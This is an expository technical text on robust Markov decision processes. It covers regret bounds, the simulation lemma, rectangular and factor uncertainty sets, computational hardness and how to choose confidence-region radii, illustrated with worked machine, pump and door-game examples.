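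They also prove a bound on regret. Let e(s, a) be a limit on the total absolute error in the estimated next-state probabilities for state s and action a. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the regret of their policy is at most

2 gamma / (1 − gamma)² × (average e along π* + average e along π_B)

and never more than the regret of the existing policy. The averages weight each error by how often the policy meets it under the true model, with later visits discounted. Their bound for the nominal policy has the same factor in front but uses the largest e anywhere. With gamma at 0.99 the factor is 19,800. If e is 0.0005 wherever π* and π_B go and 0.5 in one state that neither visits, the bounds are 19.8 and 9,900. Returns can't differ by more than 200 in such a problem, so the nominal bound guarantees nothing.

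Finding the best policy by this measure is NP-hard even for a rectangular uncertainty set, and the best policy may have to be randomized. For example, suppose one change to the policy gains 1 under the first of two models and nothing under the second, while another gains nothing under the first and 1 under the second. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected gain of one half under either model.

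Petrik and colleagues suggest an approximation that treats the estimated transition probabilities for the existing policy's actions as exact. The existing policy, π_B, then has the same return under every model in the set, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. This is reasonable if most of the data come from running π_B. The resulting plan tends to depart from π_B only where the data support the change.

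Measuring regret against an existing policy can also protect a bad status quo. Switching from running the machine to retiring it could gain 6.4 or lose 60, and switching from retiring it to running it could gain 60 or lose 6.4. Because either switch could lose, two owners using this criterion with the same records and the same uncertainty set would both keep their current plans, even if one plans to run the machine and the other plans to retire it.

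## When a small transition error causes a large loss

The regret bounds depend on errors in a policy's estimated return, but a planner is more likely to know about errors in the transition table, for instance that no probability is off by more than 0.01. An error of that size can cause almost no loss or a large one, depending on how many steps it accumulates over and how much the affected states differ in value.

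### The simulation lemma

Let d be the largest amount of probability that the estimate puts on the wrong next states in any row of the table. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 1/(1 − gamma). For any policy π,

|J(π, P) − J(π, P-hat)| ≤ gamma × d / (1 − gamma)²

This is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh.

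To prove it, imagine a system that follows the estimate at every step, and replace the estimate with the true model one step at a time, beginning with the first. Each replacement changes the average value of the next state by

sum over s' of [ P(s' | s, a) − P-hat(s' | s, a) ] × V-hat(s')

where V-hat is the value of the policy under the estimate. Moving a probability of d between states changes this average by at most d times the difference between the highest and lowest values, which is at most d/(1 − gamma). The discounts on the successive replacements are gamma, gamma² and so on, which add up to gamma/(1 − gamma). Multiplying the two gives the lemma.

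The machine example shows both factors. Suppose the estimate of p is 0.99 and the truth is 0.98. If p were 0.98 for only one period, the owner would lose 0.99 × 0.01 × 50.3, or about 0.498. But the error recurs in every period that the machine works. With each period weighted by its discount, the machine works for an expected 33.6 periods, so the total loss is 33.6 × 0.498, or about 16.7. This equals the gap between the forecast return of 50.3 and the true return of 33.6.

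A longer effective horizon therefore increases the loss in two ways, because each wrong move can lose more and there are more chances to make one. An error in the rewards is multiplied by the horizon only once. If every reward is off by 0.01 and gamma is 0.99, the return changes by at most 1.

The lemma overstates the damage when d is large or gamma is close to 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a bound that nobody can improve, and shows that the original lemma is its best linear approximation as the errors approach zero. When the rewards are known, a short argument gives the exact limit. Simulate the true and the estimated system side by side, so that at each step they make the same move with probability at least 1 − d. Until they part they collect the same rewards, so their returns differ by at most

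1/(1 − gamma) − 1/(1 − gamma × (1 − d))

| gamma | Highest possible return | d | Simulation lemma | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |

The machine reaches this limit. If its owner believes p is 1.00 but it is really 0.99, the forecast return is 100 and the actual return is 50.3. No MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 is more sensitive to an error of that size. How much of the return an error can remove depends on the size of d relative to 1 − gamma. When they are equal, the error can remove about half of the return, and when d is a tenth of 1 − gamma, it can remove about 9 percent.

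The largest error in the table is hard to measure and may be in a state that the policy never reaches. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the true system. Jiang also warns that a model can score well on a common measure of accuracy and still have a large d. Many programs learn to predict the next state, such as the next video frame, by minimizing the distance between the predicted and observed frames. The predicted frame can be close to the real one and still be one that the real system never produces, in which case d is 1, its largest possible value.

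A small distance between the predicted and actual next states is good enough if the value changes smoothly with the state. If V-hat changes by at most L per unit of distance, a prediction that misses by 0.01 changes the value of the next state by at most 0.01 L. Linear-quadratic control has smooth values of this kind, and the nominal controller's loss is proportional to the square of a small error. The machine does not have smooth values because its only states are working and broken.

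### The action gap

The nominal policy can be optimal under the true model even when its estimated return is far off. If a transition error changes every policy's return by at most B, it changes the difference between any two policies' returns by at most 2B. The nominal policy is therefore still optimal if its estimated return exceeds every other policy's by more than 2B. If another policy is better under the true model, the regret relative to that policy is the amount by which the error changed the difference between their returns, minus the estimated difference.

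Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a problem with a single decision in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* to argue that the nominal policy can do worse than choosing at random. A good state gives a total reward of 1 and a bad state gives −1. The first action leads to the good state with probability slightly above one half, say 0.51, and otherwise to the bad state. The second leads to either with equal probability. The first action is then worth 0.02 and the second is worth 0, so the nominal policy takes the first. If the first action's true probability of reaching the good state is 0.49, it is worth −0.02, while choosing between the two actions by coin toss is worth −0.01.

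Dong and colleagues conclude that the nominal policy is not robust to even the slightest perturbation. A slight perturbation can reverse the ranking of the two actions, but it causes only a slight loss. The planner would have to misjudge the probability by 0.26 to lose 0.5 compared with the second action. The example also perturbs only the first action. If the chance of the good state can fall by the same amount for either action, the first keeps its lead of 0.02 in the worst case, and the nominal policy is also the robust one.

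In smooth problems, every error shifts the decision a little, and the loss grows with the square of the error. Problems with discrete actions behave similarly when they involve many separate decisions. Suppose the action gaps are spread evenly over some range and the planner misjudges each comparison by e. The planner can then choose wrongly only where the gap is below e. The number of such decisions is proportional to e, and each wrong choice loses less than e, so the total loss is again roughly proportional to e². A large loss requires either a few high-stakes decisions or an error that builds up over many steps.

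### Rare disasters and long chains

Consider a machine that never breaks down and earns 1 per period, or 1.1 if its owner removes a safety guard. Without the guard, there is a probability x in each period that a fire follows in the next one. A fire costs 500, and the machine then continues as before. With gamma at 0.99, keeping the guard is worth 100 and removing it is worth

110 − 49,500 x

so the owner should keep the guard if x is above about 0.0002. If x is 0.001, removing it is worth only 60.5. But 400 periods without a guard would pass without a fire 67 percent of the time. An owner with such a record estimates x at zero, forecasts 110 and removes the guard.

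The error of 0.001 matters here because it moves probability to an outcome that is worse by 500. In the original machine, an error of 0.001 in p changes the return by about 2.4. A robust planner with data from 400 periods without a fire would set a 95 percent upper limit on x of about 0.0075 and keep the guard. That limit would fall below 0.0002 only after about 15,000 periods without a fire. If removing the guard is safe, the robust planner gives up a return of 10 in the meantime.

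Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, construct two nearly identical MDPs in which the nominal policy is fragile for another reason. Going right pays 1 immediately. Going left begins a long journey with a single reward at the end, which is worth 1.01 after discounting. In the first MDP the journey always succeeds. In the second, each move after the first fails with probability 0.01, and a failure means that the traveler gets nothing. With m such moves, going left in the second MDP is worth

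1.01 × 0.99^m

This is just below 1 for a single risky move, 0.61 for 50 and 0.37 for 100. A planner who treats the first MDP as exact goes left to gain 0.01. If the second MDP is the true one and there are 100 risky moves, this planner loses 0.63, more than they would by choosing at random.

No single failure in this example is severe, but a journey with 100 risky moves fails 63 percent of the time. Li, Lan and Zhao attribute the fragility to sparse rewards, because the reward depends on completing the whole chain. The example also works only if the final reward grows with the length of the journey to offset discounting. For 100 risky moves, the final reward must be about 2.8 when gamma is 0.99 and about 38,000 when gamma is 0.9. If rewards have a fixed limit, journeys much longer than the effective horizon are worth too little to produce a large loss.

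### A theorem about the worst case

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that the nominal policy's worst-case return can be lower than the robust policy's by at least

c / (1 − gamma)

where c is positive. The highest possible return also grows as 1/(1 − gamma), so they conclude that the nominal policy can be as bad as an arbitrary one, up to a constant factor.

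The proof uses two states and an uncertainty set of two models. Going right from the first state gives a reward of about −1 and leads to the second. Going right from the second state gives a reward of 1 under both models, but the system stays there under the estimated model and goes back to the first state under the other. With gamma at 0.99, always going right has a return of 98 under the estimated model and −0.5 under the other. The robust policy never leaves the first state and has a return of 0 under both.

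The constant c is therefore only about 0.005 in the proof, so the guaranteed gap is half a unit in a problem where returns can reach 100. To avoid losing that half unit, the robust planner gives up 98 units if the estimate is right.

The theorem also proves nothing about small errors. The same action leads with certainty to different states in the two models, so d is 1, its maximum. If going right from the second state instead sent the system back with probability 0.01, always going right would return 96.1. That policy would remain better than staying in the first state until the probability of being sent back reached about 0.99.

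### Merged states

Robust planning has a clearer advantage when the error comes from treating several states as one. Suppose running a machine fast earns 1 per period when it is new and nothing once it is worn, while running it slowly always earns 0.1. Every machine is worn after one period. A planner who merges new and worn into one state and gives them equal weight estimates that running fast earns 0.5 per period, or 50 in total with gamma at 0.99. Running fast earns only 1 in total, while running slowly earns 10. A robust planner who allows for the machine being worn values running fast at 0 and runs it slowly.

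Petrik and Subramanian, in *RAAM*, turn this idea into a general method. Ordinary planning with merged states fixes how much weight each original state has within its group. Their method lets nature choose the weights. Let ε be the smallest error with which a single value per group can approximate the optimal values. The guaranteed limits on the loss, compared with the best policy that takes the same action throughout each group, are:

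| Method | Limit on the loss | gamma = 0.9 | gamma = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 4 gamma ε / (1 − gamma)² | 360 ε | 39,600 ε |
| Worst-case weights | 2 ε / (1 − gamma) | 20 ε | 200 ε |

Some problems come arbitrarily close to each limit. The proof for the worst-case weights is similar to that of the regret bound for robust policies, which applies because the true weights are among those nature may choose. With fixed weights, the planner can also overvalue a bad policy, as it did with running the machine fast.

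The rectangularity assumption is often unrealistic, but it suits this problem well because a merged state can stand for a different original state each time the system returns to it. It therefore makes sense to let the transition probabilities change between visits.

Petrik and Subramanian tested the robust method and a fixed-weight method on a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. Both methods solved the ordinary version reliably. Petrik and Subramanian then added a reward for a tilted position close to falling, which only a bad policy could collect. The robust method was much less sensitive to this reward, and a round of its calculations took 8.8 milliseconds, compared with 8.7 for the fixed-weight method. The researchers designed the change to expose the weakness of fixed weights, and they acknowledge that not every problem will benefit from the robust method.

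### Whether the loss vanishes as the estimate improves

For a fixed gamma and a finite table, the nominal policy's regret goes to zero as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh gave a bound for the nominal policy that is proportional to the largest total absolute error in any next-state distribution. Kara and Yüksel's *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* proves that this bound, multiplied by the largest possible cost per step, also holds with continuous and hidden states.

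With continuous states, however, the predicted positions can converge to the true ones while this error stays at its maximum. In a counterexample by Kara and Yüksel, a planner guesses a number between −1 and 1 at each step, without any observations, and the cost is the squared difference between the guess and the number. The number starts at 1. From 1 or −1 it jumps to 1 or −1 with equal chance, and from anywhere else it moves to 0. The estimated model differs only in that its jumps fall short by 1/n, so the number lands on 0.999 or −0.999 when n is 1,000. It then moves to 0 and stays there, so the planner can guess it exactly. With gamma at 0.99, the forecast cost is below 1 for every n, but the true cost is 99.

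The best guesses are the same under both models, so only the forecast is wrong here. This error would cause a loss if the planner could give up 50 in reward at the start to avoid the task. A nominal planner would refuse for every n and end up 49 worse off.

The loss occurs because the true system behaves differently at 1 and at 0.999. Kara and Yüksel prove that the loss vanishes if the distribution of the next state changes continuously with the current state and action, the estimates converge consistently for nearby states and actions, costs are bounded and continuous, and the set of actions is closed and bounded. With hidden states, the distribution of observations must also vary continuously with the state, in a strong sense. When the planner sees the full state, their theorem requires a nominal policy that is optimal from every starting state. Otherwise the policy could take any action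 in states that the estimated system never visits but the true system might.

### Long-run averages

These guarantees weaken as gamma approaches 1, and they can fail completely for a planner who maximizes the long-run average reward per step. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives a simple example. A system starts in a state with zero reward and, at each step, moves with probability ε to a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. The long-run average is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is zero, so an arbitrarily small error can change the average from its minimum to its maximum. Discounting reduces this effect. When ε is 0.001, the discounted return is 9 percent of the maximum if gamma is 0.99 and 91 percent if gamma is 0.9999.

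Wang and Atia also compare a robust planning algorithm with a nominal version on three small problems. In each, the planner chooses between a risky action and an alternative, and the nominal version treats the midpoint of each uncertain range as exact. The long-run averages from the state where the planner chooses are:

| Problem | Chance of the good outcome for the risky action | Risky action, at the midpoint | Risky action, worst case | Alternative, at the midpoint | Alternative, worst case |
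|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The nominal version settled on the risky action in all three and still chose it after the longest runs. More computation could not help, because the risky action is optimal in the midpoint model and longer runs only solved that model more accurately. The robust version settled on the alternative.

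The possible errors in these problems are large. In the third problem, the estimated chance that the risky action succeeds is 0.5, and the action remains the better choice until that chance falls below 0.4. If every chance between 0.1 and 0.9 is equally likely, the risky action is better with probability 5/8 and is also better on average. An arbitrarily small error can cause a jump in value only for the alternative in the first problem. That alternative has a small chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its long-run average reward is 1 if the chance is positive and 0 if it is zero.

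## Whether the uncertainty set matches the real error

A robust planner's guaranteed minimum return holds whenever the true model is in the uncertainty set. If the set also contains many models that could never be true, the planner gives up return to guard against errors that can't happen. Rectangularity, which most authors assume, often causes this problem.

### Two forms of rectangularity

An uncertainty set U is state-action rectangular if the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for every other pair. U is then the product of the sets U(s, a), so any combination of allowed rows makes an allowed table. In a state rectangular set, the probabilities can vary independently across states, but those for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

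Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions in one state and a single action in another. Let x and y be the probabilities of a particular move under the two actions, and z the probability of a move from the other state. If x, y and z can each take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the uncertainty set is state-action rectangular. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and y is always twice x, the two actions are linked, and the set is only state rectangular. If z must also equal x, the states are linked too, and the set is not rectangular in either sense.

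An uncertainty set is state rectangular if combining any two of its transition tables, with the rows for some states copied from the first and the rest from the second, always produces a table that is also in the set.

### When one error becomes two

Suppose a pump at a remote site has a faulty switch that flips by itself with probability x in each period. The pump earns 1 per period while it is on and nothing while it is off. A flip turns it off if it was on, and on if it was off. The owner estimates x at 0.10 but thinks it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. With gamma at 0.99 and the pump on at the start, its return is

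50 + 0.5 / (1 − 0.99 (1 − 2x))

This is 54.6 at x = 0.05, 52.4 at 0.10 and 51.6 at 0.15. The error in x hardly matters, because the pump is on about half the time in the long run whatever x is.

A rectangular set allows the flip probability to differ between states, so its worst case is 0.15 when the pump is on and 0.05 when it is off. The pump is then on for a quarter of the time in the long run, and its return is 28.6. The true worst case is 51.6, so the excess pessimism is 23.0. If someone offered 40 for the pump at the start, a planner using the rectangular set would sell it and lose between 11.6 and 14.6, depending on the true x.

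When states share an unknown parameter, a rectangular uncertainty set, which allows a different value in each state, adds pessimism only if the worst value differs between states. Suppose a machine passes from new to worn and has the same unknown breakdown rate in both states. The highest rate is the worst in each, so the worst case is the same whether or not the rates can differ.

The rectangular set would be right for the pump if the two flip rates could differ. Vibration from the running pump might loosen the switch, so that it flips more often when the pump is on. The set also fits if two separate mechanisms cause the flips and the owner estimated each rate from separate records. Even then, both rates are unlikely to be at their worst together. If each has a 2.5 percent chance of lying beyond its unfavorable limit, and the errors are independent, both do so about once in 1,600 cases.

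### What rectangularity makes possible

Planners accept this pessimism because rectangularity lets them solve the problem one state at a time. Grand-Clément collects the main results in notes from November 2026. These results require the uncertainty set to include its boundary, and some also require it to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its models.

| Uncertainty set | Does the robust Bellman equation give the best guaranteed return? | Can the best policy need randomness? | Can it need memory? |
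|---|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | Yes | No | No |
| State rectangular and convex | Yes | Yes | No |
| State rectangular but not convex | Only among policies without memory | Yes | Yes |
| Not rectangular | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

In the first two cases, one policy is optimal for any starting state, fixed or random, so the planner needs to compute it only once.

A game with two doors shows why randomness and memory can matter. One door always leads to a prize of 1 and the other to nothing, and the planner returns to the doors after each visit. The planner doesn't know which door has the prize, so U contains two models. This is Grand-Clément's example with a different story. Always choosing the same door has a worst-case return of 0. With gamma at 0.99, tossing a coin on every visit has a return of 24.9 under either model. Tossing a coin only on the first visit, then using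 the result to choose the prize door every time, raises this to 49.3.

The set is state rectangular, since only one state has uncertain transitions, but it is not convex. To make it convex, we add the models in which the first door leads to the prize with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The set now includes p = 0.5, which makes the doors identical and leaves the planner nothing to learn. The best guaranteed return falls to 24.9, which the planner can achieve by tossing a coin on every visit.

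If the states are linked, there may be no policy that is best from every start. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, an unknown p between 0 and 1 affects two states. The first state pays 1 − p on average. In the second, the planner can take 0 or accept a bet worth 2p − 1. A planner who is sure to start in the second state should refuse the bet, because it loses 1 if p is 0. A planner who is equally likely to start in either state should accept it half the time, which guarantees

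0.5 (1 − p) + 0.5 × 0.5 (2p − 1) = 0.25

whatever p is. Refusing the bet guarantees 0. The bet is useful as a hedge, since it pays off when p is high and the first state pays off when p is low. A rectangular planner can't use this hedge, because its worst case puts p at 1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

Grand-Clément also proves a converse, that a convex set must be state rectangular if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting state. It must also be state rectangular if the robust Bellman equation always gives the correct value. A convex set that isn't state rectangular can still work for particular rewards, but a planner can't rely on that. The Bellman equation minimizes separately in each state, so it effectively replaces any set with the smallest state-rectangular set that contains it. For the pump with a single shared x, it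 would still return 28.6.

### Computational cost

For rectangular sets, robust value iteration needs about as many rounds as standard value iteration, because each round of either one multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, gamma. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the starting guess is zero and gamma is 0.99, Grand-Clément's bound implies that 691 rounds are enough to bring every value within 0.1 of its correct value. The same calculation applies to a standard MDP.

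The extra computation comes from the work done in each round. With a state-action rectangular set, the planner must solve a small minimization for every state and action. If the set consists of upper and lower limits on each probability, the planner can sort the next states by value once per round and use that order for every state and action. This is consistent with the nearly equal running times that Petrik and Subramanian measured for their robust and fixed-weight methods. A state-rectangular set takes more work because the planner may need to randomize, so it must solve a max-min problem in each state.

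Other standard methods slow down more. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and in the robust version each evaluation requires solving another MDP, in which nature is the decision maker and its actions are the allowed transition probabilities. Linear programming slows down even more. The linear program for a standard MDP needs only one variable per state, but the exact one that Grand-Clément derives for state-action rectangular sets needs variables for every deterministic policy. With 20 states and two actions, there are more than a million such policies.

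The problem is much harder for general sets. Grand-Clément's proof that evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard starts from a well-known NP-hard problem, deciding whether a map has a tour that visits every place once before returning to the start. The states are the places on the map, and the only reward is 1 for each visit to the start. Nature chooses the transition probabilities to minimize the return, subject to the rule that the probabilities of entering each place add up to 1. The lowest possible return comes from a tour that visits every other place once before returning, because it keeps the system away from the start for as long as possible. With 10 places and gamma at 0.99, the return can be as low as 10.5 only if such a tour exists. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore also decide whether any map has such a tour.

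The set in this proof is convex and its constraints are simple, so the difficulty comes from the links between states. Finding the policy with the best worst-case return is NP-hard even over just two arbitrary transition tables.

### Fixed and changing models

A robust planner must also decide whether to assume that the true model is fixed but unknown or that it can change from period to period. If it can change, the worst case depends on what nature, the adversary in the robust model, has observed when it picks the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases: nature picks before seeing the current state, after seeing the state but before seeing the action, or after seeing both.

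For the pump, suppose that x applies to both states at any given moment but may change between periods. The worst-case returns are:

| How x behaves | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Fixed for good | 51.6 |
| Nature chooses it each period before seeing whether the pump is on | 32.5 |
| Nature chooses it each period after seeing whether the pump is on | 28.6 |

In the last case, nature can use 0.15 whenever the pump is on and 0.05 whenever it is off, which is exactly what the rectangular set allows. In the middle case, nature's choice can depend only on the previous state, but that state is a good predictor of the current one because the switch seldom flips.

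The large losses require x to follow the state of the pump. If x drifts with the seasons or as the switch ages, regardless of whether the pump is on, the return can't fall below 51.6. The probability that the pump is on after t periods is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2x1)(1 − 2x2) … (1 − 2xt)

where x1 to xt are the flip rates in those periods. This is lowest when every rate is 0.15. So allowing for change over time is not a sufficient reason to accept the rectangular worst case.

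For state-action rectangular sets and convex state-rectangular sets, the best guaranteed return is the same whether the model is fixed or changes each period. For state-rectangular sets, this requires nature to choose before seeing the action. Iyengar's earlier result covered only stationary policies, but this one also lets the planner remember and learn. With such a set, learning during use doesn't raise the planner's guaranteed return, because learning is useless under the worst fixed model, as it is when p = 0.5 in the door game.

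The results differ for the original door game, with its two models:

| What nature can do | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Leave the prize behind one door for good | 49.3 |
| Move it before each choice | 24.9 |
| Move it after seeing each choice | 0 |

A fixed model suits sampling error, or a part that differs from the one in the records, because the probabilities are wrong but stay the same, and data can reveal them. The middle row suits a competitor who can't see the planner's next move, and the last row suits one who can. Merging states also produces changing probabilities.

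Transition probabilities can also fluctuate at random. Grand-Clément proves that if a new transition table is drawn independently in each period, only the average table affects the return. If the original machine's p is redrawn every period as 0.98 or 1.00 with equal chance, continuing is worth 50.3, the same as with p fixed at 0.99. If p is drawn once and then stays the same, continuing is worth 66.8 on average. A planner who knows the average can therefore ignore independent fluctuations, but can't ignore uncertainty about a p that stays fixed.

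### Factor models

Several researchers have looked for sets that link the states but are still easy to solve. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build every row of the transition table from a few shared distributions, called factors:

P(s' | s, a) = u1(s, a) w1(s') + … + ur(s, a) wr(s')

The planner knows the weights u, which are at least zero and add up to 1 for each state and action. The factors w1 to wr are uncertain. Each factor might represent a cause such as the weather or the progress of a disease. In the simplest example, two states share one factor, so the next state has the same distribution from either.

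Any uncertainty set fits this description with enough factors, so the general version is as hard as before. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore assume that nature chooses each factor separately, an assumption they call r-rectangularity. They prove that an optimal robust policy then needs neither randomness nor memory, and give an efficient algorithm for finding it. They describe the model as significantly less conservative than earlier approaches because it can link probabilities in different states.

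The 2026 notes considerably weaken this argument. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest state-action rectangular set that contains it. In the worst case, each factor leads to states with low values. Those values don't depend on the previous state, so the same choice of factor is worst for every row that uses it, and the links between rows don't make the worst case any milder. If a factor model gives a higher worst-case return, the comparison must be with some other rectangular set, such as one that lets each row vary more widely.

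The pump also shows this limit. Its worst-case return is 51.6 with a shared x and 28.6 over the smallest rectangular set. These two numbers would be equal for an r-rectangular set, so no choice of separate factors can represent the pump's single switch. A factor model may still be a good way to build a set when there are too few data to estimate each row separately. The planner does not need to know the weights exactly, because the problem stays tractable if they vary separately for each state and action.

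The theorem fails if the reward depends on the next state. In a standard MDP, the planner can replace such a reward with its average, but here the average depends on the uncertain probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that finding a policy's worst-case return is then NP-hard, even with a single factor. Policies with memory can also do better than stationary ones. In an example with two states and one factor, the best stationary policy has a worst-case return of −33.3 when gamma is 0.99, while a policy that uses what it observes in the first periods guarantees −25.2.

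### Limits on the number of deviations

Limiting how often the model can depart from the estimate can also reduce pessimism. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the transition probabilities can differ from the estimated ones at most k times in a run. The planner adds the number of deviations so far to the state, which makes k + 1 copies of the original states. A version of the robust Bellman equation solves this enlarged problem.

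For the original machine, let the estimate of p be 0.99 and let a deviation lower it to 0.98 for one period. Nature does the most damage by using its deviations immediately, so the value of continuing with k of them left is

V(k) = 1 + 0.9702 V(k − 1)

beginning with V(0) = 50.3. Continuing is worth 49.8 with one deviation and 45.9 with ten. It first drops below 40 with 32, so an owner who expects fewer than that keeps the machine. With no limit, the rectangular set gives 33.6.

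This model suits rare events such as storms or occasional bad deliveries. It fits poorly when the estimate of p is simply too high, because the true p then differs from 0.99 in every period, and a machine that lasts 50 periods has had 50 deviations. It also assumes that the planner can tell when a deviation has occurred, but an owner whose machine survives a period can't tell whether its chance of surviving was 0.98 or 0.99.

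A more general version is k-rectangularity, which Goyal and Grand-Clement credit to Mannor and colleagues. Learning the true transition probabilities in some states may narrow down what is possible in the others. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, this learning can lead to at most k different sets of possibilities. A state-rectangular set has k equal to 1, because learning about one state reveals nothing about another. With a limit of 10 deviations, k is 11.

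The planner adds to each state a label recording which possibilities remain. With k labels, this multiplies the number of states by at most k. If the pump's x could be only 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, four labels would be enough: one for each value, and one for before the planner has learned anything. If x can be any number in the range, no finite number of labels is enough.

Unlike the factor model, k-rectangularity can therefore represent a shared cause whose worst value differs between states. But Grand-Clément points out that it needs much more information than an ordinary robust MDP. The planner must observe the actual probabilities in each state it visits, not just where the system went next. The method also assumes a fixed number of steps in which no state occurs twice, and it is unclear how to extend it to an endless process. Some sets need a very large k, which makes the enlarged problem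 impractical.

None of these methods gives the pump's owner an efficient general way to plan with one unknown x. But checking a given policy is easy when only one number is in doubt. The owner can compute the policy's return at, say, 100 values of x between 0.05 and 0.15, using an ordinary calculation with a fixed transition table for each value. The lowest return from keeping the pump would be 51.6, which is enough to reject the offer of 40.

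## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

The pump's owner has to choose the range x = 0.05 to x = 0.15 before finding the worst case within it. An uncertainty set of radius zero gives the standard MDP, so choosing between the robust and standard formulations is partly a matter of choosing how large the radius should be. In some problems, a wide range of radii gives the same policy.

### The switching radius

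For the original machine, continuing and retiring are equally good when 1 + 0.99p × 40 = 40, which gives p = 0.98485. The estimate is 0.99, so the robust policy switches from continuing to retiring at a radius of 0.00515. The owner only needs to judge whether the estimate could plausibly be too high by more than that, and doesn't need an exact radius.

At the switching radius, the machine breaks down in 1.5 percent of periods instead of 1 percent. With 400 periods of records, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the switch is about one standard error from the estimate. A machine with p = 0.98485 would break down four or fewer times in 400 periods about 27 percent of the time, so the owner can't rule out that value. If the records covered 1,600 periods with 16 breakdowns, the corresponding probability would be about 5 percent.

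In a larger problem, the planner can compute the nominal policy once, then compare its worst-case return with the robust value at a series of increasing radii. While the two are equal, the nominal policy is also robust. The switching radius is the first at which the nominal policy's worst-case return falls below the robust value, and the gap is the worst-case return lost by keeping the nominal policy. Small steps are safer than repeatedly halving an interval, because the worst-case returns of two policies can cross more than once. If the switching radius is well beyond any plausible error, the planner can use the nominal policy without choosing a radius.

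### Confidence regions

The usual way to set a radius is to make the set a confidence region. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a standard formula for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With S states, A actions and n observations of a given state and action, the radius is

√( (2/n) × ln( S × A × 2^S / δ ) )

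All the true rows then lie within their radii with probability at least 1 − δ. The total-variation distance is half the L1 distance, and it is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The machine has two possible next states and only one uncertain row, so S is 2 and we can replace S × A by 1. With n = 400 and δ = 0.05, the L1 radius is √(0.005 × ln 80) = 0.148 and the total-variation radius is 0.074. The lower limit on p is therefore 0.916. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95 percent lower limit of 0.977. If the estimate stayed at 0.99, the formula would require about 83,000 periods of records to bring the total-variation radius below 0.00515, while the two-standard-error rule would require about 1,500.

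The formula gives such a large set because it holds for any true probabilities, including those near one half, where counts vary most. Breakdowns are rare, so their counts vary much less. Petrik and Russell suggest that the Bernstein inequality, which accounts for the variance, could make such sets smaller.

The factor 2^S also makes the radius grow with the number of states. They derive a smaller radius, with S²A in place of SA2^S, for a planner who already knows how the states rank by value. With three actions, 400 observations of each state and action, and δ = 0.05, the total-variation radii are:

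| States | General formula | Ranking of states known |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Suppose one of the 20 states is a dead end with no further reward. With a radius of 0.16, nature can send the system there with probability 0.16 at every step. If gamma is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, no policy can guarantee a return above 6, although returns of 100 may be possible.

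Petrik and Russell reduced this pessimism in their experiments by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. That would be dangerous in the safety-guard example, where the records contain no fires.

### Why a good policy needs a smaller set

A Bayesian planner can instead build a credible set, which contains the true row with a chosen probability given the data and the prior. Petrik and Russell draw many rows from the updated belief, measure how far each lies from the average row, and choose the smallest radius that leaves out no more than the permitted share of the draws. If the owner of the machine starts by treating every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the 95 percent lower limit is again about 0.977. A more informative prior would narrow the set.

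Even a credible set is larger than necessary. To guarantee a policy's return, the planner needs only a lower limit on the average value of the next state, one number for each row. A region that contains the whole row limits that average for every possible assignment of values to states, so it has to be larger. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95 percent region has to extend 3.1 standard errors in every direction for five next states, and 11.1 for 100. A 95 percent lower limit on one average is only 1.6 standard errors below the estimate.

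Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF, uses this difference. For a given assignment of values to states, it finds the lower limit on each row's average. It then builds a small set containing at least one distribution whose average is no higher than that limit, and solves the robust MDP. If the set contains no such distribution for the resulting values, RSVF adds those values to its list of assignments, enlarges the set to include one for every assignment on the list, and repeats. The final set does not have to contain the true row with high probability.

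One test used a single transition to five states worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated data sets and a target of 95 percent confidence. At that target, the estimated lower limit should exceed the true value about 5 percent of the time. It did so 5 percent of the time with RSVF and never with the confidence and credible regions. In two complete MDPs, one of them a model of population control, no robust method's lower limit ever exceeded the true value. RSVF gave the highest lower limits but was still more cautious than its target required.

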